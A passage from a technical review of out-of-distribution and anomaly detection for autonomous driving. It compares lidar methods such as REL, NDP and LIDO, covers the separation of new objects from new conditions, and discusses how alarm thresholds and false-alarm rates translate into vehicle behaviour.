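| RbA | 0.81% | 100% | 24.04% | 1.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.11% | 82.37% | 2.25% | 1.7% |

About 0.08% of the scored points are unknown, so dropout is barely better than random. Maximum logit finds the most objects but raises about 90 false alarms for each one it finds. RbA, which flags points that match no known class, was among the best methods on camera images, but its FPR95 here is 100%, the same as LR's on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

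Nekrasov and colleagues report that the network often labels large unknown objects as pedestrians or other vehicles. In one scan, it labels a chair on the road "other vehicle", and the maximum logit shows high confidence. They suggest that familiar surroundings lead the network to choose a known class with confidence. They also note that only a few dozen of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan belong to unknown objects, and that distant objects return very few points. The ensemble does better because its three networks sometimes disagree even when each is confident.

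The rarity of unknown points lowers AP but cannot explain the poor FPR95, so confident mistakes are probably the larger problem. In a control experiment that supports this, Nekrasov and colleagues ran camera detectors on the front images of the validation set and scored the lidar points visible in them. RbA had an AP of 37.12%, far above the lidar ensemble's 6.94%, although unknown points may be more common in the front view than in the whole scan. The camera detectors still had an FPR95 of 62% to 78%. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute this partly to label conventions, since car parks have no class in Cityscapes but are known in SemanticKITTI, and partly to imperfect alignment between camera and lidar.

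### Relative energy learning

In November 2025, Li and colleagues introduced relative energy learning (REL), which trains a small additional branch of Mask4Former to recognise synthetic outliers. For each point, the branch outputs K logits zₖ for the known classes and K extra logits uₖ for unknown objects. The OOD score compares the two groups:

s(x) = log Σₖ exp(uₖ) − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

If the softmax covers all 2K outputs, this score is the log-odds that the point is unknown. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the score unchanged, so REL avoids the weakness of plain energy described earlier. The training loss is a standard binary classification loss that gives each outlier point 100 times the weight of an ordinary point.

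Pasting objects from other datasets into a scan creates problems with point density and occlusion, so Li and colleagues make the outliers from the road itself, in a procedure called Point Raise:

1. Pick a random road point and collect all points within a random radius of 25 to 75 cm.
2. Pull the patch together by moving its far points towards the sensor.
3. Raise each point by a random height of 25 to 75 cm and label the patch as an outlier.

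Without the second step, the result would be a flat slab floating above the road. Suppose a patch extends from 9.5 to 10.5 metres from the sensor. The setting Li and colleagues chose moves the far edge to about 10 metres, which halves the depth. The strongest pull they tried would move nearly all the points to about 9.5 metres away, like a small wall.

On the STU test set, REL had an AP of 10.17%, an FPR95 of 21.69% and an object recall of 33.98%. The synthetic outliers contributed most of the gain. On the validation set, training on unlabelled points instead of these raised patches lowered AP from 10.68% to 1.52%. Replacing the relative energy loss with the loss from VOS lowered AP only to 9.81% but raised FPR95 from 9.60% to 25.07%.

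### The Neural Distribution Prior

In April 2026, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the rough patches with smoother ones. They use Perlin noise, a technique from computer graphics for drawing natural-looking textures, in which neighbouring points have similar values:

1. Pick a road patch with a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 metres and compute a noise value for each of its points.
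2. Keep the 30% of points with the highest values and rescale those values to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Raise each point by its value times 40 cm.
4. Group the raised points by distance and keep only the largest group as the outlier.

Noise that changes gradually produces a bump with sloping sides. REL's random heights instead scatter neighbouring points up and down by as much as half a metre.

The method (NDP) also trains on void points, which belong mostly to a few kinds of object, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps. Treating these as certain outliers could teach the network to recognise bins rather than unknown objects in general. If σ is the predicted probability that a void point is unknown, its loss is

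max(0, 0.9 − σ)

so training stops pushing once the probability reaches 0.9. The raised patches count as full outliers. (The printed loss for them has the signs reversed, which would reward high scores on ordinary points.)

The last component addresses the imbalance between known classes. Vegetation makes up more than a quarter of SemanticKITTI's points, while people and bicycles are well below 1%. A network may be uncertain about most bicycles but hardly ever about the road, so the same raw score can mean different things. NDP learns a table with one short vector for each output and compares every point's logits with it through attention. This produces a weight w of at least 1, which multiplies the score:

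s(x) = w · log( (Σₖ exp(zₖ) + Σₖ exp(uₖ)) / Σₖ exp(zₖ) )

Suppose two points each have a raw score of 0.5. If one has logits typical of a bicycle, its weight can stay at 1. If the other's logits fit no learned pattern, a weight of 4 would raise its score to 2.

Without w, this score would rank points in the same order as REL, because the logarithm equals log(1 + exp(s)), which increases with REL's score s. The validation results can therefore help separate the effect of the weights from the effect of training.

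| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Void points as the only outliers | 2.09% | 22.51% |
| Void points and raised patches, both as full outliers | 11.03% | 8.28% |
| Raised patches only | 67.10% | 1.92% |
| Complete method without the weights | 58.69% | 3.02% |
| Complete method | 74.24% | 1.43% |

Most of NDP's lead over REL must come from something other than its learned weights, since NDP reaches 58.69% without them and REL reached 10.68%. The smoother patches are the obvious explanation, but NDP also gives outlier points 10,000 times the weight of ordinary ones rather than 100 times, and none of the reported experiments changes only the shape of the patches.

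The soft label matters little. Raising the target for void points from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers AP by just over one percentage point, to 73.06%, whereas training them with the same loss as the raised patches lowers it to 11.03%. The void loss cannot exceed 0.9 per point, so it probably helps by limiting how strongly the void points influence training.

NDP largely preserves the average segmentation quality of the known classes. Average panoptic quality, which combines an F1 score for whole regions with their overlap, is 52.37% on STU's ordinary validation sequence, against 52.73% for the original network. Individual classes change much more, with road falling from 71.46% to 40.37% and terrain rising from 30.79% to 65.09%. Road quality hardly changes on SemanticKITTI, so the drop could be peculiar to this one STU sequence, but road is the most important class for a driving system to recognize.

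### Many points, few objects

On the test set, NDP reached an AP of 61.31% and an FPR95 of 3.30%. The paper describes the AP as more than ten times the previous best, which is true relative to the ensemble's 5.17%, but it is about six times REL's 10.17%.

Even an FPR95 of 3.30% means many false alarms. In a scan of 100,000 points with 30 unknown ones, a threshold that catches 95% of the unknown points would flag 28 or 29 of them and about 3,300 ordinary points, for a precision below 1%. The lidar makes ten scans per second. STU's evaluation counts only about 37% of all points as ordinary. With only those included, there would be about 1,200 false alarms per scan and precision would be 2.3%.

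A car would need a stricter threshold. The high AP indicates that precision is much better when the detector doesn't have to catch 95% of the unknown points, but the object scores show how much more the detector misses at stricter thresholds.

| Method | AP | Object recall | Object precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.95% | 26.14% | 1.1% |
| REL | 10.17% | 33.98% | 7.0% |
| NDP | 61.31% | 25.58% | 40% |

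NDP finds slightly fewer objects than plain maximum logit and clearly fewer than REL. Its advantage is fewer false alarms, about 1.5 per object found compared with about 13 for REL. Both REL and NDP group flagged points into objects by distance, so the results also depend on the grouping and the threshold. A looser threshold might raise NDP's recall but lower its precision.

The detector may have partly found some of the objects counted as missed in its 25.58% recall. As with small obstacles in camera images, a few wrongly flagged points around a small object can push its overlap below the limit, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted outlines are imprecise. AP also gives more weight to large objects and, with lidar, to nearby ones, which return more points. NDP's object recall was 50.50% on the validation sequences, about twice its test result, which is a further reason for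 caution.

### Does a raised road look like debris?

Raised patches and STU's staged objects are both compact, sit on the road and are mostly less than a metre high. The network may have learned to find unfamiliar bumps on a flat surface, which would work well on STU and less well elsewhere. It cannot flag everything that sticks out of the road, because cars and pedestrians do so too and have to keep low scores.

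In other respects, the patches are unrealistic. Both procedures change only the positions of points, so a patch presumably keeps the reflection strength of asphalt. The patches also cast no laser shadow, as a real object would, and they leave a gap where their points used to be. Li and colleagues say their noise does not model occlusion but works well in practice. The results on real objects support the claim that it works, since a network that had learned only these artefacts could hardly reach an AP of 61.31% on scans that don't contain them.

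SemanticKITTI tests detection on different objects, since many of its held-out structures and objects stand beside the road. NDP's AP there is 70.12%, compared with 67.32% for REL and 53.86% for maximum logit, so the gains are far smaller than on STU. Li and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the held-out classes. It would also fit the view that raised patches help most with objects that resemble them. Even these gains may be inflated, because NDP trains on void points, which include kinds of object that overlap with the held-out classes.

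Objects that don't look like a bump are harder to judge. A yoga mat lying flat barely rises above the road, and a cable hanging across the road doesn't touch it. STU contains yoga mats, but the published scores combine all its objects. Separate results for each type would show whether the detector finds flat objects as well as it finds buckets.

### LIDO: no outliers in training

Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, avoid the question by training without outliers of any kind. Their network, LIDO, has two branches. One learns a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each known class. A point gets a high score from this branch only if it is unlike every prototype and also has a high softmax entropy. The other branch trains the features f′ of known points to have a squared length of at least r = 5, in the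 hope that those of unknown points stay shorter. Its score is

max(0, 1 − ‖f′‖²/r)

and LIDO averages the two. On the validation set, the branches had APs of 14.82% and 16.67% on their own and 27.53% together, so they seem to make different mistakes.

LIDO's test AP of 14.99% is higher than REL's, but its FPR95 of 34.29% is worse, and NDP is much better than both methods on both metrics. Mosco and colleagues don't compare LIDO with REL or NDP. LIDO had a harder task than REL because it trained only on SemanticKITTI, while REL also used a sequence recorded with the STU car. LIDO takes 90 milliseconds per STU scan on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card, which is just fast enough to process ten scans per second. An ensemble that runs its networks one after another takes 2.6 seconds per scan.

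Mosco and colleagues also built three test sets by inserting computer models of sofas, bathtubs, pianos and other household objects into real scans. They kept only the nearest point in each direction, so an inserted object hides whatever is behind it, which did not happen in the older KITTI tests. They estimated reflection strength from the surface's material and angle. The ranking changes on these sets. With one object per scan, the ensemble had an AP of 18.34% on nuScenes scans and LIDO had 6.79%, while on SemanticKITTI scans LIDO had 10.60% and the ensemble 6.20%.

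Distance remains a severe problem on real scans. The table gives AP on the STU validation set.

| Distance | Deep ensemble | LIDO |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 7.63% | 40.77% |
| 10–20 m | 8.49% | 44.07% |
| 20–30 m | 3.42% | 5.51% |
| 30–40 m | 0.38% | 0.21% |
| 40–50 m | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Some of the decline occurs because distant objects return few points, which lowers AP by itself. But nearly all of LIDO's advantage is within 20 metres. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts within half a second and brakes hard needs about 21 metres to stop.

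## 2020–2026: telling new kinds of object from new conditions

For a network trained without sofas or snow, a sofa in the snow is a new kind of object in a new condition, and a single out-of-distribution (OOD) score does not separate the two. Some researchers want a detector to flag every departure from the training data, while others want it to flag only the sofa and expect the network to cope with the weather.

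### Two aims for one score

The main argument for flagging everything is that networks can fail silently under new conditions. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, note that changes in lighting or sensor condition can greatly reduce accuracy, and that in some specialised imaging systems they are a sign of equipment failure. They split an image into a blurred version x_L, which holds its coarse structure, and the remaining fine detail x_H. In their definition of covariate shift, the coarse structure keeps its distribution, but the detail that goes with it changes:

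P_test(x_L) ≈ P_train(x_L), with P_test(x_H | x_L) ≠ P_train(x_H | x_L)

Viviers and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in an image's fine detail and semantic shift as a change in its coarse content. These definitions suit sensor noise, and the detector was tested on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. The definitions fit road scenes less well, because nightfall changes the coarse brightness of a street full of familiar objects, and a cable on the asphalt is a new object that consists mostly of fine detail.

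*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues, on the contrary, that treating new conditions as OOD contradicts the primary goal of machine learning, which is to generalize beyond the training data. The blurred-dog test by Zhang and colleagues follows the same principle.

The choice can change whether a whole dataset counts as known or unknown. Images of house numbers are standard unknowns for CIFAR-10 networks, but in the full-spectrum benchmark for handwritten digits they are known classes in a new style, so a detector should accept them. The energy score failed on this benchmark because it accepted photographs of textures, objects and scenes as well as the house numbers.

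The paper's own score, SEM, tries to subtract the effect of the conditions. It fits one density p(x) to features from the top of the network, which reflect both content and style. A second density p(x_n) uses the means and standard deviations of the first layer's features, which mostly reflect style. With the sign reversed so that higher means more likely OOD, the score is

s(x) = log p(x_n) − log p(x)

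The table shows the calculation with invented values.

| Scene | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | Density alone, −log p(x) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar street, dry | −10 | −4 | 10 | 6 |
| Familiar street, snow | −18 | −12 | 18 | 6 |
| Sofa on a dry street | −18 | −4 | 18 | 14 |
| Sofa on a snowy street | −26 | −12 | 26 | 14 |

SEM suits an engineer who wants alarms only for new kinds of object, such as sofas, while density alone suits one who also wants alarms for new conditions, such as snow. However, SEM's subtraction works only if content and style are independent. If snowploughs appear only in snow in the training data, the two densities partly measure the same thing, and the subtraction removes some of the content too.

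Wang and colleagues measured the two kinds of shift separately on a classifier trained on ImageNet. For new conditions, they used corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of known classes. For new classes, they used an easy and a hard set of ImageNet categories that the classifier had not learned. The table gives the AUROC for separating each group from ordinary test images.

| OOD score | Corrupted photographs | Artistic renditions | New classes, easy | New classes, hard |
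|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 64.63% | 80.53% | 80.16% | 75.01% |
| Maximum logit | 67.92% | 86.71% | 80.28% | 75.05% |
| Energy | 68.05% | 87.04% | 79.76% | 74.96% |

Replacing maximum softmax with energy raises the AUROC on renditions by 6.5 points and hardly changes it on new classes. This is an improvement if a detector should flag every departure from the training data, but a step backwards if it should flag only new classes, because it is now more likely to flag a drawing of a dog. Wang and colleagues average the AUROC columns, which treats higher as always better, but they also propose outlier-aware accuracy, a metric meant to account for the tension between coping with new conditions and detecting them.

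Distance-based detectors show the same reversal on driving data. They did best overall in *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems*, which counts three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks (small deliberate changes that mislead a network) as OOD. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, where detectors are not meant to flag snow, the Mahalanobis distance and embedding density did badly.

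Wang and colleagues also found that the two shifts can appear at different depths in a network, which gives detectors a way to tell them apart. With classes held out from the same dataset, the strongest activations in the early layers matched those of familiar images, and only those in later layers differed. Images of house numbers changed the early activations as well, because their colours and textures differ from those of CIFAR-10.

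### Adapting to each image

In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) first measured how much bad conditions harm pixel detectors. They added random smog, colour shifts and blur to the 30 public images of Fishyscapes Static. The pasted objects stayed the same, so the conditions account for the whole change in the detectors' performance.

| Method | AP, original | AP, altered | FPR95, original | FPR95, altered |
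|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 19.09% | 10.52% | 23.99% | 100% |
| Maximum logit | 38.64% | 23.60% | 18.26% | 89.94% |
| Entropy maximization | 72.91% | 52.31% | 13.57% | 100% |
| PEBAL | 92.08% | 57.02% | 1.52% | 97.17% |
| PEBAL with ATTA | 93.61% | 87.14% | 1.15% | 2.94% |

PEBAL looks almost perfect on the original images. On the altered ones, it has to flag nearly every known pixel to catch 95% of the unknown ones. ATTA prevents most of this by adjusting the network to each image:

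1. Batch-normalization layers rescale a network's features using averages saved during training. ATTA measures how far the new image's own averages and variances are from the saved ones and turns the distance into a probability P that the conditions are new.
2. It mixes the two sets of averages according to P, and does the same for the variances:

   μ̂ = P · μ_image + (1 − P) · μ_train

3. It fits two Gaussians to the OOD scores of the image's pixels and treats the lower group as known and the higher group as unknown. It ignores pixels that fall between them.
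4. It uses these provisional labels for one training step on the network's final block, which makes the predictions more confident. The next image starts from the original network again.

If a feature averages 1 in training and 3 in a foggy image, and P is 0.9, the layer subtracts 2.8 instead of 1, which removes most of the fog's effect. In clear weather, P is close to 0, so the layer relies almost entirely on the saved average. Averages from a single image are unreliable. On RoadAnomaly, using them alone gave an AP of 48.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixture.

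On RoadAnomaly, PEBAL alone had an AP of 45.1% and an FPR95 of 44.6%. ATTA reduced the FPR95 to 33.6%. Most of the improvement came from ATTA's first two steps, which alone raised AP to 55.8%, while the training step alone raised it to 48.1%. ATTA's result in the table is somewhat inflated because Gao, Yan and He chose its settings on those altered images. They kept the same settings for the other datasets.

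ATTA helped weaker detectors less and sometimes made them worse. With the energy score, FPR95 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found rose from 41.8% to 43.3%. A more general concern is that fitting two Gaussians always produces a higher-scoring group, even though most driving images contain no unknown object. The training step could therefore train the network to treat difficult but familiar pixels as unknown. The method also takes extra time for every image, and its first stage needs batch normalization, which the Swin backbones of many mask-based detectors don't use.

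### Training on new objects and new conditions together

ATTA adapts a network that has already been trained, while Gao and colleagues, in *Generalize or Detect?*, looked for a way to teach a network during training to tell new kinds of object from new conditions. They first tested methods designed only to detect new objects or only to generalize to new conditions. Networks trained to detect outliers also gave high OOD scores to cars in altered colours and pedestrians in unusual clothing. The evidence is a set of example images, which doesn't show how often such false alarms occur.

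They measured both aims at once on two datasets. ACDC-POC has 200 real images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, with unknown objects added by an image generator. MUAD is synthetic, and they used 240 of its images, which contain animals, rubbish bins and other unknowns in shifted conditions. All methods in the table use the segmentation network DeepLabv3+. "Image changes" means training with random blur, colour, contrast and similar alterations, and RobustNet is a method for coping with unfamiliar conditions.

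| Training | ACDC-POC AP | ACDC-POC FPR95 | ACDC-POC mIoU | MUAD AP | MUAD FPR95 | MUAD mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.92% | 55.50% | 46.89% | 1.34% | 72.78% | 29.47% |
| Image changes | 2.09% | 72.79% | 48.60% | 0.99% | 81.08% | 29.42% |
| RobustNet | 4.39% | 62.65% | 47.41% | 2.27% | 58.64% | 32.18% |
| PEBAL | 20.67% | 14.35% | 45.59% | 7.81% | 47.56% | 29.08% |
| RPL | 77.84% | 1.20% | 46.35% | 27.70% | 24.45% | 29.86% |
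| Outliers and image changes | 80.65% | 1.30% | 46.76% | 20.97% | 20.37% | 27.83% |
| Gao and colleagues | 82.41% | 1.01% | 54.12% | 36.08% | 18.74% | 31.33% |

The random image changes made unknown objects harder to find on both datasets. RobustNet had a worse FPR95 than standard training on ACDC-POC but a clearly better one on MUAD, so training for new conditions does not always harm detection.

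The evidence that outlier training harms segmentation in new conditions is weak. RPL is designed not to change the original network's class labels, yet its mIoU is 0.5 points below standard training on one dataset and 0.4 points above it on the other, presumably because the starting networks differed slightly. PEBAL's deficits of 1.3 and 0.4 points are not much larger than these differences.

Gao and colleagues train on the generated street scenes described earlier, which cover 100 cities, five kinds of weather, and both day and night. Each Cityscapes image has a generated counterpart with the same layout under other conditions, so a patch of dry asphalt can be compared with the same patch in snow.

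The training loss has three parts. Let uᵢ be the OOD score of a known pixel in the original image, u_c that of a known pixel in the generated one, and u_o that of an unknown pixel:

L = Σ max(0, λ₁ − (u_o − uᵢ)) + Σ max(0, λ₂ − (u_o − u_c)) + Σ max(0, (u_c − uᵢ) − λ₃)

The first two parts push unknown objects above known pixels in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The third applies only to matching pixels and keeps the score from rising much just because the weather has changed. (The printed third part is max(0, λ₃ + u_c − uᵢ), which would push snowy asphalt below dry asphalt. The text asks only for similar scores, and the margins fit that reading, since λ₁ = λ₂ + λ₃ for both networks tested.)

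With the DeepLabv3+ margins of 10, 5 and 5, suppose dry asphalt scores 1, the same asphalt in snow scores 9, and a sofa scores 10. The three parts of the loss are then 1, 4 and 3, for a total of 8. If training lowers the snowy asphalt to 4 and raises the sofa to 11, all three parts become zero.

The first training stage trains only a separate copy of the network's last layer, which is used to compute the OOD score. The second stage also trains the features and adds the usual segmentation loss. The next table compares the results with those of earlier detectors that use the same kind of network. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95.

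| Test set | RPL | Gao and colleagues, DeepLabv3+ | Mask2Anomaly | Gao and colleagues, Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 71.61%, 17.74% | 74.60%, 16.08% | 79.70%, 13.45% | 90.17%, 7.54% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 83.49%, 11.68% | 88.06%, 8.21% | 88.70%, 14.60% | 91.92%, 7.94% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 85.93%, 0.58% | 90.71%, 0.26% | 93.30%, 0.20% | 95.29%, 0.07% |
| ACDC-POC | 77.84%, 1.20% | 82.41%, 1.01% | 73.77%, 3.60% | 90.42%, 0.46% |
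| MUAD | 27.70%, 24.45% | 36.08%, 18.74% | 39.32%, 41.24% | 45.65%, 24.70% |

The pixel scores improve everywhere. Compared with Mask2Anomaly, mIoU also rises, from 47.3% to 51.8% on ACDC-POC and from 23.4% to 28.4% on MUAD. The paper calls its results on these two datasets the best for both aims, but RobustNet has a higher mIoU on MUAD. Detection of whole obstacles improves little or not at all. On RoadObstacle21, component F1 rises from 56.7% to 58.0% with DeepLabv3+ and falls from 69.8% to 68.7% with Mask2Former.

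This training improves segmentation most at night. With DeepLabv3+, mIoU on the night images of ACDC-POC is 35.4%, which is still poor but higher than RPL's 24.4%. In fog, mIoU is two points lower than RPL's.

In further experiments on RoadAnomaly, most of the benefit came from the varied conditions. Training with new objects alone gave an AP of 83.7%. Adding separate images with new conditions raised it to 87.6%, and combining both in the same image raised it to 89.1%. Generating the object and the conditions in a single step added one more point. The images are not enough without the new loss. Training Mask2Anomaly on them with its own loss raised its AP from 79.7% to 85.5%, but also raised its FPR95 from 13.5% to 22.4%.

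Image generators produced the objects in both the training scenes and ACDC-POC, so the network could have learned generation traces common to both, but one result is evidence against this. Mask2Anomaly reached an AP of 74.5% on ACDC-POC when trained on objects made by the same generation method as the test set, hardly better than the 73.8% it reached with pasted COCO objects. With the complete generated scenes, it reached 86.2%.

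### Monitoring the whole scene

The BRAVO challenge tests how accurate segmentation networks are under altered conditions and how well they detect unknown objects. Its data include Cityscapes images with generated objects, synthetic rain or lens flare. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used these images to test monitors that give each image a single score and flag any kind of departure from the training data.

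Keser and colleagues built a monitor that doesn't need access to the perception network. A frozen vision model turns each Cityscapes training image into one feature vector, and a density model learns how these vectors are distributed. The monitor raises an alarm when a new image's feature vector has low density under this model. They compared four families of vision model (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO) and five ways of modelling the features, including average similarity to the training images and a normalizing flow.

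The best combination was Grounding DINO with a flow. The table compares it with a large CLIP model, also with a flow. The figures are again miss rates, this time counted over whole images.

| Test images | What is new | Grounding DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | objects | 16% | 37% |
| BRAVO, generated objects | objects | 2% | 43% |
| Cityscapes, light synthetic fog | conditions | 36% | 67% |
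| Cityscapes, dense synthetic fog | conditions | 0% | 21% |
| BRAVO, lens flare | conditions | 5% | 47% |
| BRAVO, synthetic rain | conditions | 0% | 4% |
| Real rain | conditions | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | conditions | 4% | 3% |
| RoadObstacle21 | both | 0% | 0% |
| Indian roads | both | 0% | 0% |

The monitor's results in rain depend on how the rain appears in the image. The synthetic rain images show drops on the lens, while the real images show only a wet scene, and Grounding DINO misses a third of the real images. Both models miss light fog much more often than dense fog.

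The results on new objects are harder to interpret. Keser and colleagues count every Lost and Found image as shifted, but these images also show different streets from Cityscapes, and a typical obstacle covers less than a thousandth of the picture, so the monitor may be reacting to the street. Testing it on images of the same places without the obstacles would show whether it is. The same doubt applies to the perfect scores on RoadObstacle21, since those roads look unlike Cityscapes even when empty. The BRAVO objects are better evidence because the background is the same, though the monitor may be detecting traces left by the generator.

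Keser and colleagues tested older out-of-distribution scores on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. GradNorm, which measures how strongly the network's gradients respond to an image, had an AUROC of 0.98 for dense fog and 0.99 for synthetic rain, but only 0.45 for the BRAVO objects, slightly worse than guessing. A score that reliably detects unusual weather can therefore still fail to detect unfamiliar objects.

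Huber's *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* tests detectors with damaged image sensors, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur. All the detectors had weaknesses, and even changes to single pixels, like those an ageing sensor produces, could noticeably alter their performance. Some sensor damage should trigger a maintenance warning, but a detector for unknown objects should ignore one dead pixel.

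*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for finer distinctions than "new object" and "new conditions", because shifts of the same type can carry different risks and need different responses. For example, denoising may be enough for a noisy image but would not help when the camera points into the sun.

### Was the network right?

A detector may flag a familiar car in fog whether or not the network labelled the car correctly. Either way, the alarm counts as false in benchmarks for new objects and as correct in benchmarks for any departure from the training data. Neither kind of benchmark measures how many alarms coincided with labelling errors.

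On the altered Fishyscapes images, PEBAL flagged 97% of the known pixels when set to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Even if the smog and blur had made the network mislabel half of the known pixels, PEBAL would have flagged at least 47% of all known pixels despite their correct labels.

Keser and colleagues tested this more directly on images of Indian roads. They used the monitor to rank the images by familiarity, then measured how accurately a Cityscapes-trained segmentation network with a ResNet-50 backbone segmented the most familiar ones.

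| Images kept | mIoU |
|---|---|
| All | 43.58% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38% |

The monitor's score contains some information about errors, since accuracy rises as the less familiar images are rejected. But rejecting three quarters of the images raises accuracy by only 5.8 points. At the threshold used for the miss rates, the monitor would flag nearly every Indian image, including those the network handled well.

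Out-of-distribution detectors miss new objects more often when they closely resemble the known classes (near-distribution shifts). Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on some car models and tested whether the maximum logit could detect others. The AUROC was 94.0% for the easier new models but 82.2% for those most like the known ones. For bird species, the AUROC fell from 88.3% to 79.3%. Montoya and colleagues found the same tendency in object detectors, which accepted more of the near unknowns than the far ones as known classes.

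New conditions can make near unknowns even harder to detect. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) matches images with text descriptions of the classes. It reports outperforming earlier methods on near unknowns by 15.26% and 18.88% on two full-spectrum benchmarks, neither of them based on road scenes.

Missing a near-distribution shift is not always an error on the road. If the network has a "car" class but no classes for individual models, "car" is the right label for an unfamiliar model, and an alarm would flag harmless novelty. Labelling an unfamiliar delivery trike "pedestrian" could be dangerous, because the planner may predict that it will move at walking pace. A test of car models would count both as misses, so a high miss rate on it is weak evidence of danger.

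There is less evidence for lidar, because none of the lidar tests described earlier changes the weather while keeping the objects the same. Falling snow and spray reflect laser pulses, adding points that a detector could mistake for debris. STU uses a different sensor from SemanticKITTI, but its objects and streets are new as well. Scanning the same street and objects with both sensors, in dry weather and in snow, would show how much the sensor and the weather each affect detection.

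## 2018–2026: from a score to an alarm in a vehicle

Most of the tests described so far produce a score for each image, pixel, box or point. Benchmark metrics don't specify what threshold to use, how long the score must stay above it, or what the car should do then. Engineers have to decide all three before a car can use the score.

### Choosing the threshold

FPR95 uses a separate threshold for each test set. Shoeb and colleagues list an FPR95 for RbA of 0.08% on the obstacle track and 22.57% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, but these values don't show how RbA would perform on both sets with a single threshold.

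Engineers can instead set the threshold using ordinary driving alone. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this for SelfOracle, a monitor for a simulated car that steers by camera. An autoencoder reconstructs the camera image, and the mean squared pixel error e is the OOD score. They fitted a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving and chose the threshold θ so that

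P(e > θ) = ε

where ε is the acceptable false alarm rate, such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. This needs no examples of unknown inputs, but it also gives no control over how many of them the monitor misses. A threshold this strict lies far out in the tail of the distribution, where a small error in the fit can change the false alarm rate a lot. The rate also holds only while the driving resembles the recordings.

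Strict limits on false alarms can reveal weaknesses that AUROC does not show. *RAPT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots rather than cars, compared detectors at a threshold that allowed false alarms in only 0.5% of episodes. Several separated normal from abnormal data reasonably well overall but detected far fewer anomalies under this limit. *RAPT* attributes the drop to overlap between the highest normal scores and the lowest abnormal ones.

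### False alarms per hour

A rate per frame can sound much lower than it is. SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built for a driving simulator, has to process at least 10 frames per second and may produce false detections in at most 0.1% of images. Its limit applies only when the radar has already found an object on a collision course. A detector that ran all the time with the same numbers would process 36,000 frames per hour and wrongly flag

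36,000 × 0.001 = 36 frames per hour

The obvious remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If false flags were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the car would have a false alarm about once in 28,000 hours. Waiting for the third frame would take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

However, consecutive frames are not independent, because they show almost the same scene. A shiny patch of road that triggers the detector in one frame will probably trigger it in the next. Suppose the 36 false flags per hour always come in runs of 20 frames, or two seconds.

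| Alarm rule | Independent frames | Runs of 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged frame | 36 per hour | 1.8 per hour |
| Two in a row | 1 in 28 hours | 1.8 per hour |
| Three in a row | 1 in 28,000 hours | 1.8 per hour |

False flags come in runs, so assuming that frames are independent underestimates the number of false alarms under the three-frame rule by a factor of 50,000. To filter out these runs, the alarm would have to wait for 21 flagged frames, during which the car travels 28 metres. Misses also come in runs, so a detector that overlooks a sofa in one frame will often overlook it in the next few.

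An hourly average can also be misleading. A car could average the same 36 flagged frames per hour over 100 hours of driving if the detector flagged every frame in one six-minute stretch of fog and no others. A useful test would therefore count separate alarms on long, continuous drives and report them by weather and road type.

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm. Slowing slightly twice an hour would be a nuisance, but emergency braking that often would be dangerous. Handing control to a person is an option only if someone is ready to take over.

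### Rejecting pixels to reduce errors

A threshold can also show which parts of a segmentation map the car should not rely on. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, measured how many pixels a network must reject to make the rest sufficiently reliable. They tested three networks trained on Cityscapes and scored each pixel by its Mahalanobis distance from correctly labelled training pixels of the predicted class.

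Unlike the original Mahalanobis detector, theirs uses the 19 softmax outputs rather than the features, and each class has its own covariance. It therefore can't separate an unknown object from a known one if their softmax outputs are the same. For the pixels below the threshold, they computed

risk = 1 − IoU,  coverage = accepted pixels / labelled pixels

where IoU is the overlap between predicted and true regions. As an example of a safety requirement, they assumed that risk must not exceed 15% and coverage must be at least 50%. The table shows the coverage that remained at 15% risk. PSPNet and DeepLab are segmentation networks, and the second part of each DeepLab name is its backbone.

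| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

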